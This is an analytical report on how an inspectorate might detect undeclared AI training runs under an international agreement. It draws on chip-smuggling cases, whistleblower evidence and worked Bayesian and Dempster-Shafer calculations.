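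Customs categories also obscure shipments of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, but the category does not show how many of those computers held AI chips. Many chips also cross borders inside finished products, which customs officers record under other headings. That may be why the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of world imports, when the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) expected it to need around 15% of global production from abroad.

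Officials also rely on the shipper's description unless they open the box. In 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers with $13 million worth of AI chips that the paperwork described as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). If the officers had not looked, the official figures would have included none of those chips.

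### Resale routes and the Super Micro case

Most known smuggling goes through intermediaries. A company buys chips for a permitted customer or country, and a broker sends them on. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that smugglers in one American case replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN". In another case, prosecutors accuse a California businessman of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He was arrested in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and the charges remain unproven.

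The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a sales manager and a contractor, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in AI technology to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts. According to the indictment, he helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a US official who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* also notes that Super Micro is not a defendant.

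Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that workers used hair dryers to remove serial numbers from the real servers and put them on the dummies. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing missing. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026. The sales manager was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

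Even in this case, the amount that reached China is uncertain. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of servers arrived, about a fifth of the total, but Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half did.

A developer can also avoid moving any chips. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. Customs records would show nothing unusual, because the chips did not move.

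### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of total chip smuggling have to include cases nobody has discovered. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate smuggling into China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate through 2025. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI built a larger model and compared its result with the two earlier estimates.

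| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up public allegations of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists detect 25% of diverted chips, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

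Much of the uncertainty about the total number of smuggled chips comes from the detection rate. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% but 2 million at a rate of 10%.

The second estimate is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, because journalists who visit sellers in China can notice chips that prosecutors elsewhere missed. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adopted some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

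The cases of Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be enough for five clusters of the size in the invented case. They may be in China, in storage, or at sites missing from Nvidia's list, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's network of owners may have ties to China, but that doesn't show where the chips are.

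These estimates measure violations of US export law, so a change in the law can alter them even if the same chips are shipped. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. An AI inspectorate would instead have to find out whether someone used unregistered chips for a forbidden run. Developers can use lawfully imported chips for undeclared training, or smuggled chips just to answer customers' questions.

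### What an insider can know

People who worked on a project may know whether its chips were training a model or serving customers, how large the run was, and whether managers ordered staff to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do research relevant to the most advanced AI. An inspectorate could plausibly keep in touch with a group that size and notice if several prominent members stopped publishing. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, so a witness may be able to point to documents. But smaller projects employ fewer potential witnesses, and a secret project may need even fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

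### Testing an insider's report

Suppose an engineer tells the inspectorate that her laboratory used 10,000 chips for a month to train a secret model. The inspectorate should first establish how she knows. If she monitored the run, she could have seen its size and duration herself. If a colleague told her about it, the inspectorate needs to find that colleague.

The details of a whistleblower's account should be specific enough to check. For example, she might remember the day a cooling failure stopped the chips. If the site's electricity use fell sharply that day, she probably had access to someone who knew what happened there. Someone guessing the date at random would be right only once in 30 tries. Interviewers must not mention the date first, or she could repeat it. A correct date would still not show that the chips were training a model, because a data centre serving customers can also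 have a cooling failure.

Documents such as job logs, invoices and internal messages can fill that gap, but they are easy to forge, particularly for a foreign intelligence service that wants to discredit the state. Inspectors can compare them with records a forger is unlikely to have, such as a manufacturer's list of the serial numbers it shipped.

The inspectorate should also ask what the engineer would gain if people believed her. She may want money, asylum or revenge on a manager. People with no complaint rarely take the risk of reporting an employer, so these motives don't make her report false. But they are a reason to demand more independent evidence, such as testimony from a second witness who did not hear the story from her. Curveball, who fabricated claims about Iraqi weapons, showed Western governments how much harm an unchecked source can do.

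The engineer may also be wrong without lying. If the chips did useful work at half the speed assumed for the 29-day run, a month of training would amount to about 5 x 10^24 FLOP, and the state would have had no duty to declare it. She could be right about the number of chips, the month and the secrecy, and still be mistaken about the violation. She might also have seen several smaller experiments and thought they were one run. The inspectorate would need the logs, or at least an account from someone who knew how the jobs were divided.

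Lie detectors are a poor substitute for these checks. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their personnel to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He suggests that even a weak result could prompt further investigation.

### Channels and protections in 2026

No existing channel is designed for reports of undeclared training under an international agreement, but some laws protect people who report related problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing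 or managing serious safety risks. This protection would not cover a technician who installed the chips for a secret run.

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act confidentially or anonymously. From August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report such breaches. These rules mainly help employees of companies within reach of American or European courts. An engineer in a secret government programme could face prosecution for disclosing state secrets, and neither law would protect her at home.

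Scher therefore proposes asylum guarantees that extend to a whistleblower's family. He also suggests financial rewards, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The SEC pays only after a successful case, so a false report is unlikely to earn anything. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule to discourage false reports. It might also have no fines to share, in which case its members would have to fund the rewards.

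Inspectors can also approach potential witnesses themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors interview staff at inspected facilities. Scher suggests that governments might oversee interviews with their own researchers to prevent misconduct. That could protect witnesses from bullying by inspectors, but a witness is unlikely to reveal a secret in front of their own government.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

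The dispute over which chips DeepSeek used to train its models shows how hard such claims are to judge without access to the company's data centres. DeepSeek's parent, the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. This was before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

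In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. It said that it had used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, not including earlier research and experiments. The company also reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the formula for training compute gives

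6 x (37 x 10^9) x (14.8 x 10^12) = 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

Dividing this by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 x 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, which is plausible for an H800. DeepSeek's figures are therefore consistent with one another, but a company hiding other chips could also have published consistent figures.

In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China. This estimate and DeepSeek's V3 report could both be right, because the estimate covered all the chips the companies could use and the report described a single training run. Many readers nonetheless thought the estimate contradicted the report.

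In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had trained its R1 model, which builds on V3, on 512 H800s for $294,000. It also acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work, which is consistent with the account of High-Flyer's early purchases.

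In December 2025, The Information reported a more serious allegation from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Intermediaries had supposedly installed them in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched". The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors date to the same month, make this kind of deception easier to believe, but they do not show that DeepSeek was involved.

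In February 2026 Reuters quoted another unnamed senior US official, who said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis of popular models in May 2026, notes that DeepSeek had reportedly trained on Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend, without disclosing this in its documentation. These accounts are compatible, because a company can use several kinds of chips.

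None of these allegations came with a public document that ties particular restricted chips to a particular run. Outsiders can't tell whether the two officials had separate evidence or were passing on the same intelligence. The parties also have interests in the outcome. US officials defend export controls, Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and DeepSeek would not want to admit using smuggled ones. An AI inspectorate would face the same uncertainty, but it could ask the simpler question of whether the run was large enough to require a declaration. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 used about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the invented case. If those figures are right, the run would not have required a declaration, regardless of where the chips came from.

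### Trade and the insider in the invented case

For the gap in the trade records, the inspectorate judges that the probability is 0.5 if the state carried out an undeclared run. The other 0.5 covers the routes that leave no gap, and hidden sites for which smugglers falsified the records. If there was no such run, it puts the probability at 0.2, to allow for unsold stock, an uncatalogued cloud company or a wrong customs code. The likelihood ratio is

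0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

The 0.2 figure applies only if the agreement already requires importers to register their chips. With today's records, an inspectorate might find a gap of this size in almost any state with a large AI industry. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.9, the ratio would be only about 1.06, and the gap would provide almost no evidence. If good records showed no gap, the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

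The inspectorate can also try to find the missing chips. If a reseller could show inspectors 6,000 of the 10,000, the remaining 4,000 would need 72 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, compared with 29 days for all 10,000. Given the Super Micro case, inspectors would be wise to switch on a sample of the reseller's servers as well as read the serial numbers.

For the insider's report, the probabilities are 0.25 if there was an undeclared run and 0.05 if there was not, so the ratio is

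0.25 / 0.05 = 5.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an analyst might estimate the chance of a whistleblower report with and without a secret training run. Suppose 5,000 people in the state work on lawful AI projects, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of making a false but believable report. The chance of at least one such report is about 5%. Suppose also that 80 people would know about a secret run, and each would have a 0.3% chance of reporting it. If a run took place, the chance of at least one true report would be about 21%, and the chance of any report, true or false, would be about 25%.

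In a state with 50,000 lawful AI workers and still 80 people in the secret project, the chance of a report would be 52% with a secret run and 39% without one. The ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.3, so an untested report from a large AI industry is much weaker evidence than one from a smaller industry. Even in the original case, silence is only weak evidence against a secret run, with a ratio of 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79, because most people who know about a secret run will never report it.

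Documents could make the report much stronger evidence. Suppose the probability of a report backed by logs that pass the inspectorate's checks is 0.15 if there was a run and 0.01 if there was not, which gives a ratio of 15. The insider in this case has given only a verbal account, so the inspectorate uses 5.

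## Combining the indicators into one probability

The inspectorate in the invented case has a likelihood ratio for each of its five signs. Bayes' rule, the odds calculation from the wet pavement example, combines them into one probability. The arithmetic takes a minute. Most of the disagreement will be about the prior and what exactly the inspectorate is estimating.

### Stating the rival hypotheses

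A testable hypothesis has to be more specific than "the state is cheating." A usable one would be that in the twelve months before the model's release, someone under the state's jurisdiction carried out a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, at home or on rented chips abroad, that the state did not declare. The rival hypothesis is that no such run took place. Exactly one of the two must be true, as Bayes' rule requires.

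The rival hypothesis, that no violation occurred, still includes suspicious behaviour such as a secret run of 9 x 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory that distilled a competitor's model against the terms of service, or a foreign intelligence service that coached the insider. When the inspectorate estimates how often a sign would appear without a violation, it must average over all of these cases, weighting each by how common it is. An analyst who considers only cryptocurrency mines and paper mills will set that figure too low and so overstate the likelihood ratio.

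Dates matter too. If the laboratory released its model in March and the unmatched chips did not arrive until October, those chips cannot have trained it, and multiplying the two ratios would treat two separate suspicions as one.

The text of the agreement partly determines what counts as a violation. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on security policy, considers a demanding case in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Under that rule, an undeclared run is a violation as soon as it starts, even if the state reports it a week later. The text should also make clear whether two runs of 6 x 10^24 FLOP on the same weights count as one.

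### Choosing a prior without past violations

No training agreement has existed, so the inspectorate has to take its prior from another field, and nuclear inspection is the obvious choice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, which is encouraging, but it also finds few known attempts at a serious violation, so the evidence is limited.

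A rough count from nuclear history shows how little evidence there is for setting a prior. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) mentions four well-known cases of secret nuclear work: Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. That is about 2% of the 182 states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024. But this is the share of states ever caught, and the inspectorate needs the probability for one particular year. If each secret programme lasted ten of the treaty's first fifty years, the share in an average year was about 0.4%. On the other hand, most of the 182 states could never have built a bomb. If only 40 had the industry to try, the share ever caught is 10%. The programme lengths and the figure of 40 are assumptions, and depending on which of them an analyst accepts, the same four cases give priors that differ by a factor of more than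 20.

Cheating may be more common under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and commits a whole government, whereas a training run can take a month, and a company might carry one out without telling its government.

Motives are harder to judge. In an online discussion of a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one commenter argued that governments frightened enough of AI to accept strict limits would probably not want a secret project either. Another replied that each side could still gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the other, so fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit and then break it. The first argument supports a prior well below 2% and the second a higher one.

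Statistics offers a formula for events that nobody has yet observed. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *k* times in *n* opportunities, the probability that it happens next time is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no opportunities and no violations, the formula gives 1/2. Every member would then be as likely as not to cheat in the agreement's first year, which is too high to be a credible prior. After five years with 60 members and no known violations, it gives 1/302, or about 0.3%. The formula is then of some use, but only if inspectors would have caught most violations.

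The evidence that prompted the inspectorate to open the case must not be counted twice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable when the IAEA looks for undeclared facilities, so many AI cases would probably begin with a tip as well. If an analyst raises the prior from 0.5% to 2% because of the insider's report, the analyst must not also multiply by the report's likelihood ratio of 5, because the prior already reflects that evidence.

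Before anyone looks at the five indicators, the inspectorate puts the probability of an undeclared training run at 2% for a state with the laboratories and money to attempt one.

### Multiplying the ratios

A probability of 2% is odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. The posterior odds are

(1/49) x 4 x 3 x 3 x 2.5 x 5 = 450/49, or about 9.2.

Odds of 9.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9.2/10.2, or about 90%. The table shows how the probability rises as the inspectorate takes each indicator into account.

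| After counting | Ratio | Odds of an undeclared run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Strong model | 4 | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| Electricity load | 3 | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| Cooling equipment | 3 | 36 to 49 | 42% |
| Gap in chip records | 2.5 | 90 to 49 | 65% |
| Insider's report | 5 | 450 to 49 | 90% |

The order in which the indicators are combined does not affect the final probability. It does affect how much each indicator seems to matter, because the same likelihood ratio moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 2%. The insider's report raises the probability from 65% to 90% here, but it would have raised it only from 2% to 9% if it had come first.

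The same result follows from counting cases. Among 100,000 hypothetical states like this one, 2,000 would have carried out an undeclared run. Given the probabilities behind the five ratios, all five signs would appear in about 67.5 of those 2,000 and about 7.4 of the other 98,000. Of the roughly 75 states with all five signs, 90% would have carried out a run.

The 7.4 is so small because the calculation multiplies five modest probabilities (0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05). This is correct only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether there was a run, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of seeing another. A lawful data centre that used the electricity, needed the cooling and bought the chips would break this condition, so the 90% holds only if we assume independence.

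### How far the answer depends on the inputs

Analysts can find out how fragile a result is by changing one input at a time. Changing the prior gives:

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 69% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 98% |

With these ratios, an undeclared run is more likely than not if the prior is above about 0.2%. Two analysts whose estimates of how often states cheat differ by a factor of 20 can therefore both conclude that a run probably took place, though the one with the lower estimate would be much less certain.

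The ratios matter at least as much. Halving any one of them lowers the posterior from 90% to 82%. Halving all five divides their product by 32 and lowers the posterior to 22%. An analyst who is slightly too suspicious of every indicator can therefore make a weak case look strong without any single error that a colleague would notice.

The same five signs would also be much weaker evidence in a larger state. The ratio was about 1.6 for the cooling equipment in a state with a hundred industrial sites, 1.06 for the chip gap with today's trade records, and 1.3 for the insider in a state with 50,000 AI workers. Using those three values, with the other two ratios and the prior unchanged, gives a posterior of 35%.

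Testing the inputs also shows where more work would help. The insider's ratio could be as low as 1.3, or as high as 15 if she provides logs that pass the inspectorate's checks. With everything else unchanged, the posterior would be about 70% in the first case and 96% in the second. The inspectorate would learn more by asking her for documents than by determining whether the electricity ratio is 3 or 3.5.

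### Signs that the inspectorate looked for and did not find

Suppose the inspectorate also checks whether prominent researchers at the laboratory have stopped publishing, as they might if they had moved to a secret project. It judges that this would happen in 55% of cases with an undeclared run and in 10% of cases without one. It looks and finds that everybody is still publishing. The probability of that is 0.45 if there was a run and 0.9 if there was not, so the ratio is

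0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

The posterior odds fall from 9.2 to 4.6, and the probability from 90% to about 82%.

A case file tends to leave such results out, because an analyst who searches for something and finds nothing may have nothing to file. Leaving them out makes the combined probability too high. If the inspectorate had run three independent checks of this strength and found nothing in any of them, the probability would be 53%. The inspectorate should list the signs it expects before it searches, then enter a ratio for each one, whether or not it finds the sign.

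Several searches that find nothing can together be strong evidence against undeclared training. If the inspectorate had looked for all five of its original signs and found none, the ratios given earlier for each missing sign would multiply to about 0.04, and the 2% prior would fall to less than 0.1%. This again assumes independence, and that the searches were as thorough as the ones behind those ratios.

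In the invented case, the inspectorate then learns that the researchers wrote all their latest papers before the suspected run and that publication was slow. The papers are no evidence of what anyone did during the run, so the inspectorate sets this sign aside and keeps its probability estimate at 90%.

### Drawing the case as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network represents this kind of reasoning as a diagram that a computer can calculate with. Each node is a question, such as whether there was an undeclared run or whether an unexplained site draws 12 megawatts. An arrow from one node to another means the answer to the first affects the probabilities of the answers to the second. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of each answer for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it. When analysts enter what they have observed, the software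 recalculates the probabilities at all the other nodes.

The multiplication above is the simplest such network, with one node for the run and an arrow from it to each of the five signs. It needs 11 probabilities, one for the prior and two for each sign. A table of every combination of the run and the five signs would need 63. The network needs fewer because analysts leave out the other arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption of independence.

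A network can also contain steps between the run and the sign. Suppose that two in three undeclared runs would take place at a hidden site, and that 80% of hidden sites would show an unexplained electricity load. The other third would take place in declared data centres or abroad, where an unexplained load would turn up in the state only by coincidence, with the usual probability of 0.2. The probability of the load, given a run, is then

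(2/3) x 0.8 + (1/3) x 0.2 = 0.6,

which is the figure the inspectorate used. But the network can also run the calculation backwards. If there was a run and inspectors see the load, the probability that the run took place at a hidden site rises from 67% to 89%. Simple multiplication cannot provide this, and inspectors need it to decide which door to knock on.

Nuclear verification researchers have built a much larger network. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an inspection in which one country, the host, has to show another that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. The inspectors use an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation but shows them only whether the object passed. The central node represents whether the host is cheating. The next covers the methods it might use, weighted by the inspecting country's estimate of how likely each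 one is. Further nodes cover how well the devices work, whether the inspectors have authenticated them, and whether a monitor at the exits would stop the host from bringing in another radioactive source as a substitute.

The probabilities for the device come from experiments on one that Britain and Norway developed. Others are, in the paper's words, "somewhat arbitrarily selected". Where analysts cannot justify a single number, they can enter limits instead, for example that a probability lies between 0.005 and 0.1. The software then searches for the lowest and highest answers those limits allow. In the invented case, with that range for the prior and fixed ratios, the answer would be "between 69% and 98%". This range reflects the analysts' uncertainty better than a single figure would, but its accuracy still depends on the diagram.

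*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) measured the gain from combining evidence. It used two streams of data to test statistical methods for detecting the diversion of highly enriched uranium. A method that analysed both streams together greatly outperformed methods that analysed each separately. When the diversion raised each stream only slightly, only the joint method detected it without an unreasonable delay. This supports adding up weak signs. However, an AI inspectorate would seldom have such regular data, since its evidence may consist of one satellite image and one conversation.

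### Keeping ignorance separate from doubt

Bayes' rule treats a prior of 2% the same whether it rests on long experience with hundreds of states or on four loosely comparable cases. Allison and Herzog distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is real randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. They think that fast-changing technology mainly adds epistemic uncertainty, and that analysts lack the data to specify probabilities with confidence.

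Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s, lets analysts leave part of their judgement uncommitted. For each piece of evidence, they divide a total of 1 among "run", "no run" and "don't know". The belief in a run is the share assigned to "run", and its plausibility is that share plus the share assigned to "don't know".

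Suppose the inspectorate is 60% confident that the insider is honest and well informed. If she is, there was a run; otherwise, her report isn't evidence either way. From her report alone, the inspectorate assigns 0.6 to "run" and 0.4 to "don't know", so belief in a run is 60% and its plausibility is 100%. The state then produces records that would rule out a run if they were genuine and complete, and the inspectorate is 50% confident that they are. From the records alone, it assigns 0.5 to "no run" and 0.5 to "don't know".

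Dempster's rule multiplies the shares. The combination in which the insider and the records are both right has a weight of 0.6 x 0.5 = 0.3, but it is impossible, so the rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.7:

- run: 0.6 x 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.43
- no run: 0.4 x 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.29
- don't know: 0.4 x 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.29

Belief in a run is now 43% and its plausibility is 71%. An official can see from the gap between them that much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whom to trust, which further checks might resolve.

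Many people find it attractive that the theory needs no prior, but that is also its main weakness here. Five independent reports that each put only 0.3 on "run" would produce a belief of 83%, whether one state in ten cheats or one in ten thousand. If the inspectorate does add a prior of 2% for a run and 98% against, the "don't know" disappears and the result is the same as with Bayes' rule. The insider's 0.6 then acts like a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, and raises 2% to about 5%.

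Dempster's rule can also give strange answers when sources conflict. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised this objection with an example about two doctors. In a version adapted to AI training, one analyst is 99% sure that a run took place in a declared data centre and gives 1% to rented chips abroad. Another is 99% sure of a hidden site and also gives 1% to rented chips. Combining their judgments with the rule makes it certain that the chips were rented, which both analysts thought very unlikely. Defenders of the rule answer that each analyst ruled out the other's preferred explanation by giving it zero, and that Bayes' rule would do no better with the same zeros. That seems right, so analysts should never assign zero to a possibility that is still open.

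### Judging in words

An inspectorate could also have experienced people discuss the file and write, without calculating a probability, that an undeclared run is "likely". Experts can consider evidence that nobody knows how to express as a ratio, such as an official's evasive answer. A verbal verdict also avoids giving invented numbers the authority of a calculation. Most writing on AI verification uses this kind of judgment. Scher ranks 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of human sources such as spies and whistleblowers as "high".

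But people read the same words differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies have since adopted a standard that defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. By that standard, priors of 0.5%, 2% and 10% would make the invented case likely, very likely and almost certain, respectively. Readers who saw only the word would not know that the difference came entirely from the prior.

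Intelligence analysts have considered numerical methods for half a century. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) cites a 1972 article on Bayes' theorem for intelligence analysis, a 1978 chapter on estimating the probability of conflict in the Middle East, and a 2005 paper on subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory.

Bayes' rule is probably the best main method for an inspectorate that answers to many governments, because a state that objects to the result can challenge specific inputs. It can argue that the 0.05 in the insider's ratio should be 0.1, and everyone can see that the posterior would then be 82%. The state has much less to challenge if a committee simply finds the case "likely". The range between belief and plausibility is still a useful warning when the evidence rests on one or two sources of unknown quality.

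### Published estimates of hidden AI projects

Real estimates of how well inspectors could detect a secret AI project would make these numbers less arbitrary, but few exist. Koopmanschap and Barten write that how large a site might go unnoticed depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information.

The most detailed attempt accompanies the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the text, the project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. They would trace the chips through manufacturers' customer records and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The remaining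 1.5% might be hidden, and the project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn that computing power into a decisive advantage.

The supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that if China competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

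Several assumptions make this estimate favourable to inspectors. The scenario is a recommendation in which the American government makes only good decisions while other countries still try to cheat. It also depends on joint control of chip production and on monitoring technology that would take a year or two to prepare. The decade figure assumes that computing power remains the main limit on progress. One critic in the online discussion thinks researchers will probably find a far more efficient algorithm that runs on modest hardware, in which case a small hidden cluster might be enough. By contrast, another commenter argues that chips mostly fail after about five years, so a secret project that could not replace them would shrink. The project's own members say they have a model of hidden sites, but that it is not obvious how a long contest between a secret project and a stricter ban would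 turn out.

The AI Futures Project's decade is also an estimate of how long a secret project would need to gain a decisive advantage, whereas the inspectorate needs to know whether anyone crossed 10^25 FLOP. At the speed assumed for the 29-day run, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cross that threshold in less than five hours. The supplement counts what China could divert before the evidence became unambiguous, so it contains little about the ambiguous evidence that an inspectorate would have to weigh in the meantime.

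One commenter thought espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a secret project in a world that had dismantled its chip factories. This is a personal guess about an extreme case, and it provides only one of the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. The other is the probability that spies would report a project that did not exist.

Any such estimate would also become outdated. Allison and Herzog use an index to model the contest between hiding and detecting nuclear programmes. They set detection at 50 and concealment at 20 today, but stress that the index is a way to structure analysis, not a prediction. In their model, concealment improves steadily with commercial technology, while detection improves in occasional jumps, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's programme. If AI follows the same pattern, an inspectorate would have to keep revising, mostly downwards, the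 probability that a hidden run produces a visible sign.

The 98.5% does bear on one number in the invented case, the trade ratio. Applied to today's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, it would leave about 300,000 untraced, even with two governments working hard to find them. That is thirty times the gap in the state's records, so gaps of 10,000 might be fairly common in states that had done nothing wrong. If they were common enough to lower that ratio from 2.5 to 1, the posterior would fall from 90% to 79%.

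## Correcting for indicators that fail together

The 90% in the invented case holds only if the five indicators are independent. Dependent indicators tend to be right or wrong together, because they share a source, a cause or an assumption, or because someone has tampered with several of them at once. After one such indicator has been counted, a second adds less than its likelihood ratio implies, and may add nothing.

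An inspectorate becomes overconfident if it multiplies the separate probabilities of indicators that tend to appear together even in a state that did nothing wrong. The multiplication makes an ordinary situation look like a rare coincidence. An undeclared run would also produce several indicators together, but that doesn't cause overconfidence.

### One report through several channels

Suppose the engineer in the invented case tells her story to the inspectorate, a journalist and a foreign diplomat. The inspectorate then has her statement, a newspaper article and a confidential note from the diplomat's government. If an analyst gives each a ratio of 5, the product is 125 and a prior of 2% rises to 72%. But if she made the story up, all three accounts are false, so the analyst should count them as a single report with a ratio of 5, which raises the prior only to 9%.

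The same problem affects evidence of innocence. Scher suggests that AI organisations could regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions attesting that no forbidden research is under way. If each employee has a 30% chance of signing a false statement and decides independently, the chance that all five sign is about 0.2%. If they all rely on the same manager's reassurance, the chance is 30%.

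### One lawful cause behind several signs

An ordinary data centre uses a lot of electricity, needs heavy cooling and buys chips. The inspectorate estimated a 0.25 probability of finding heavy cooling equipment at an unexplained site with no training run, but that figure applies before anyone has looked at electricity records. Once the inspectorate has found an unexplained load of 12 megawatts, the probability is much higher even without a run, because most things that use that much electricity also give off a lot of heat.

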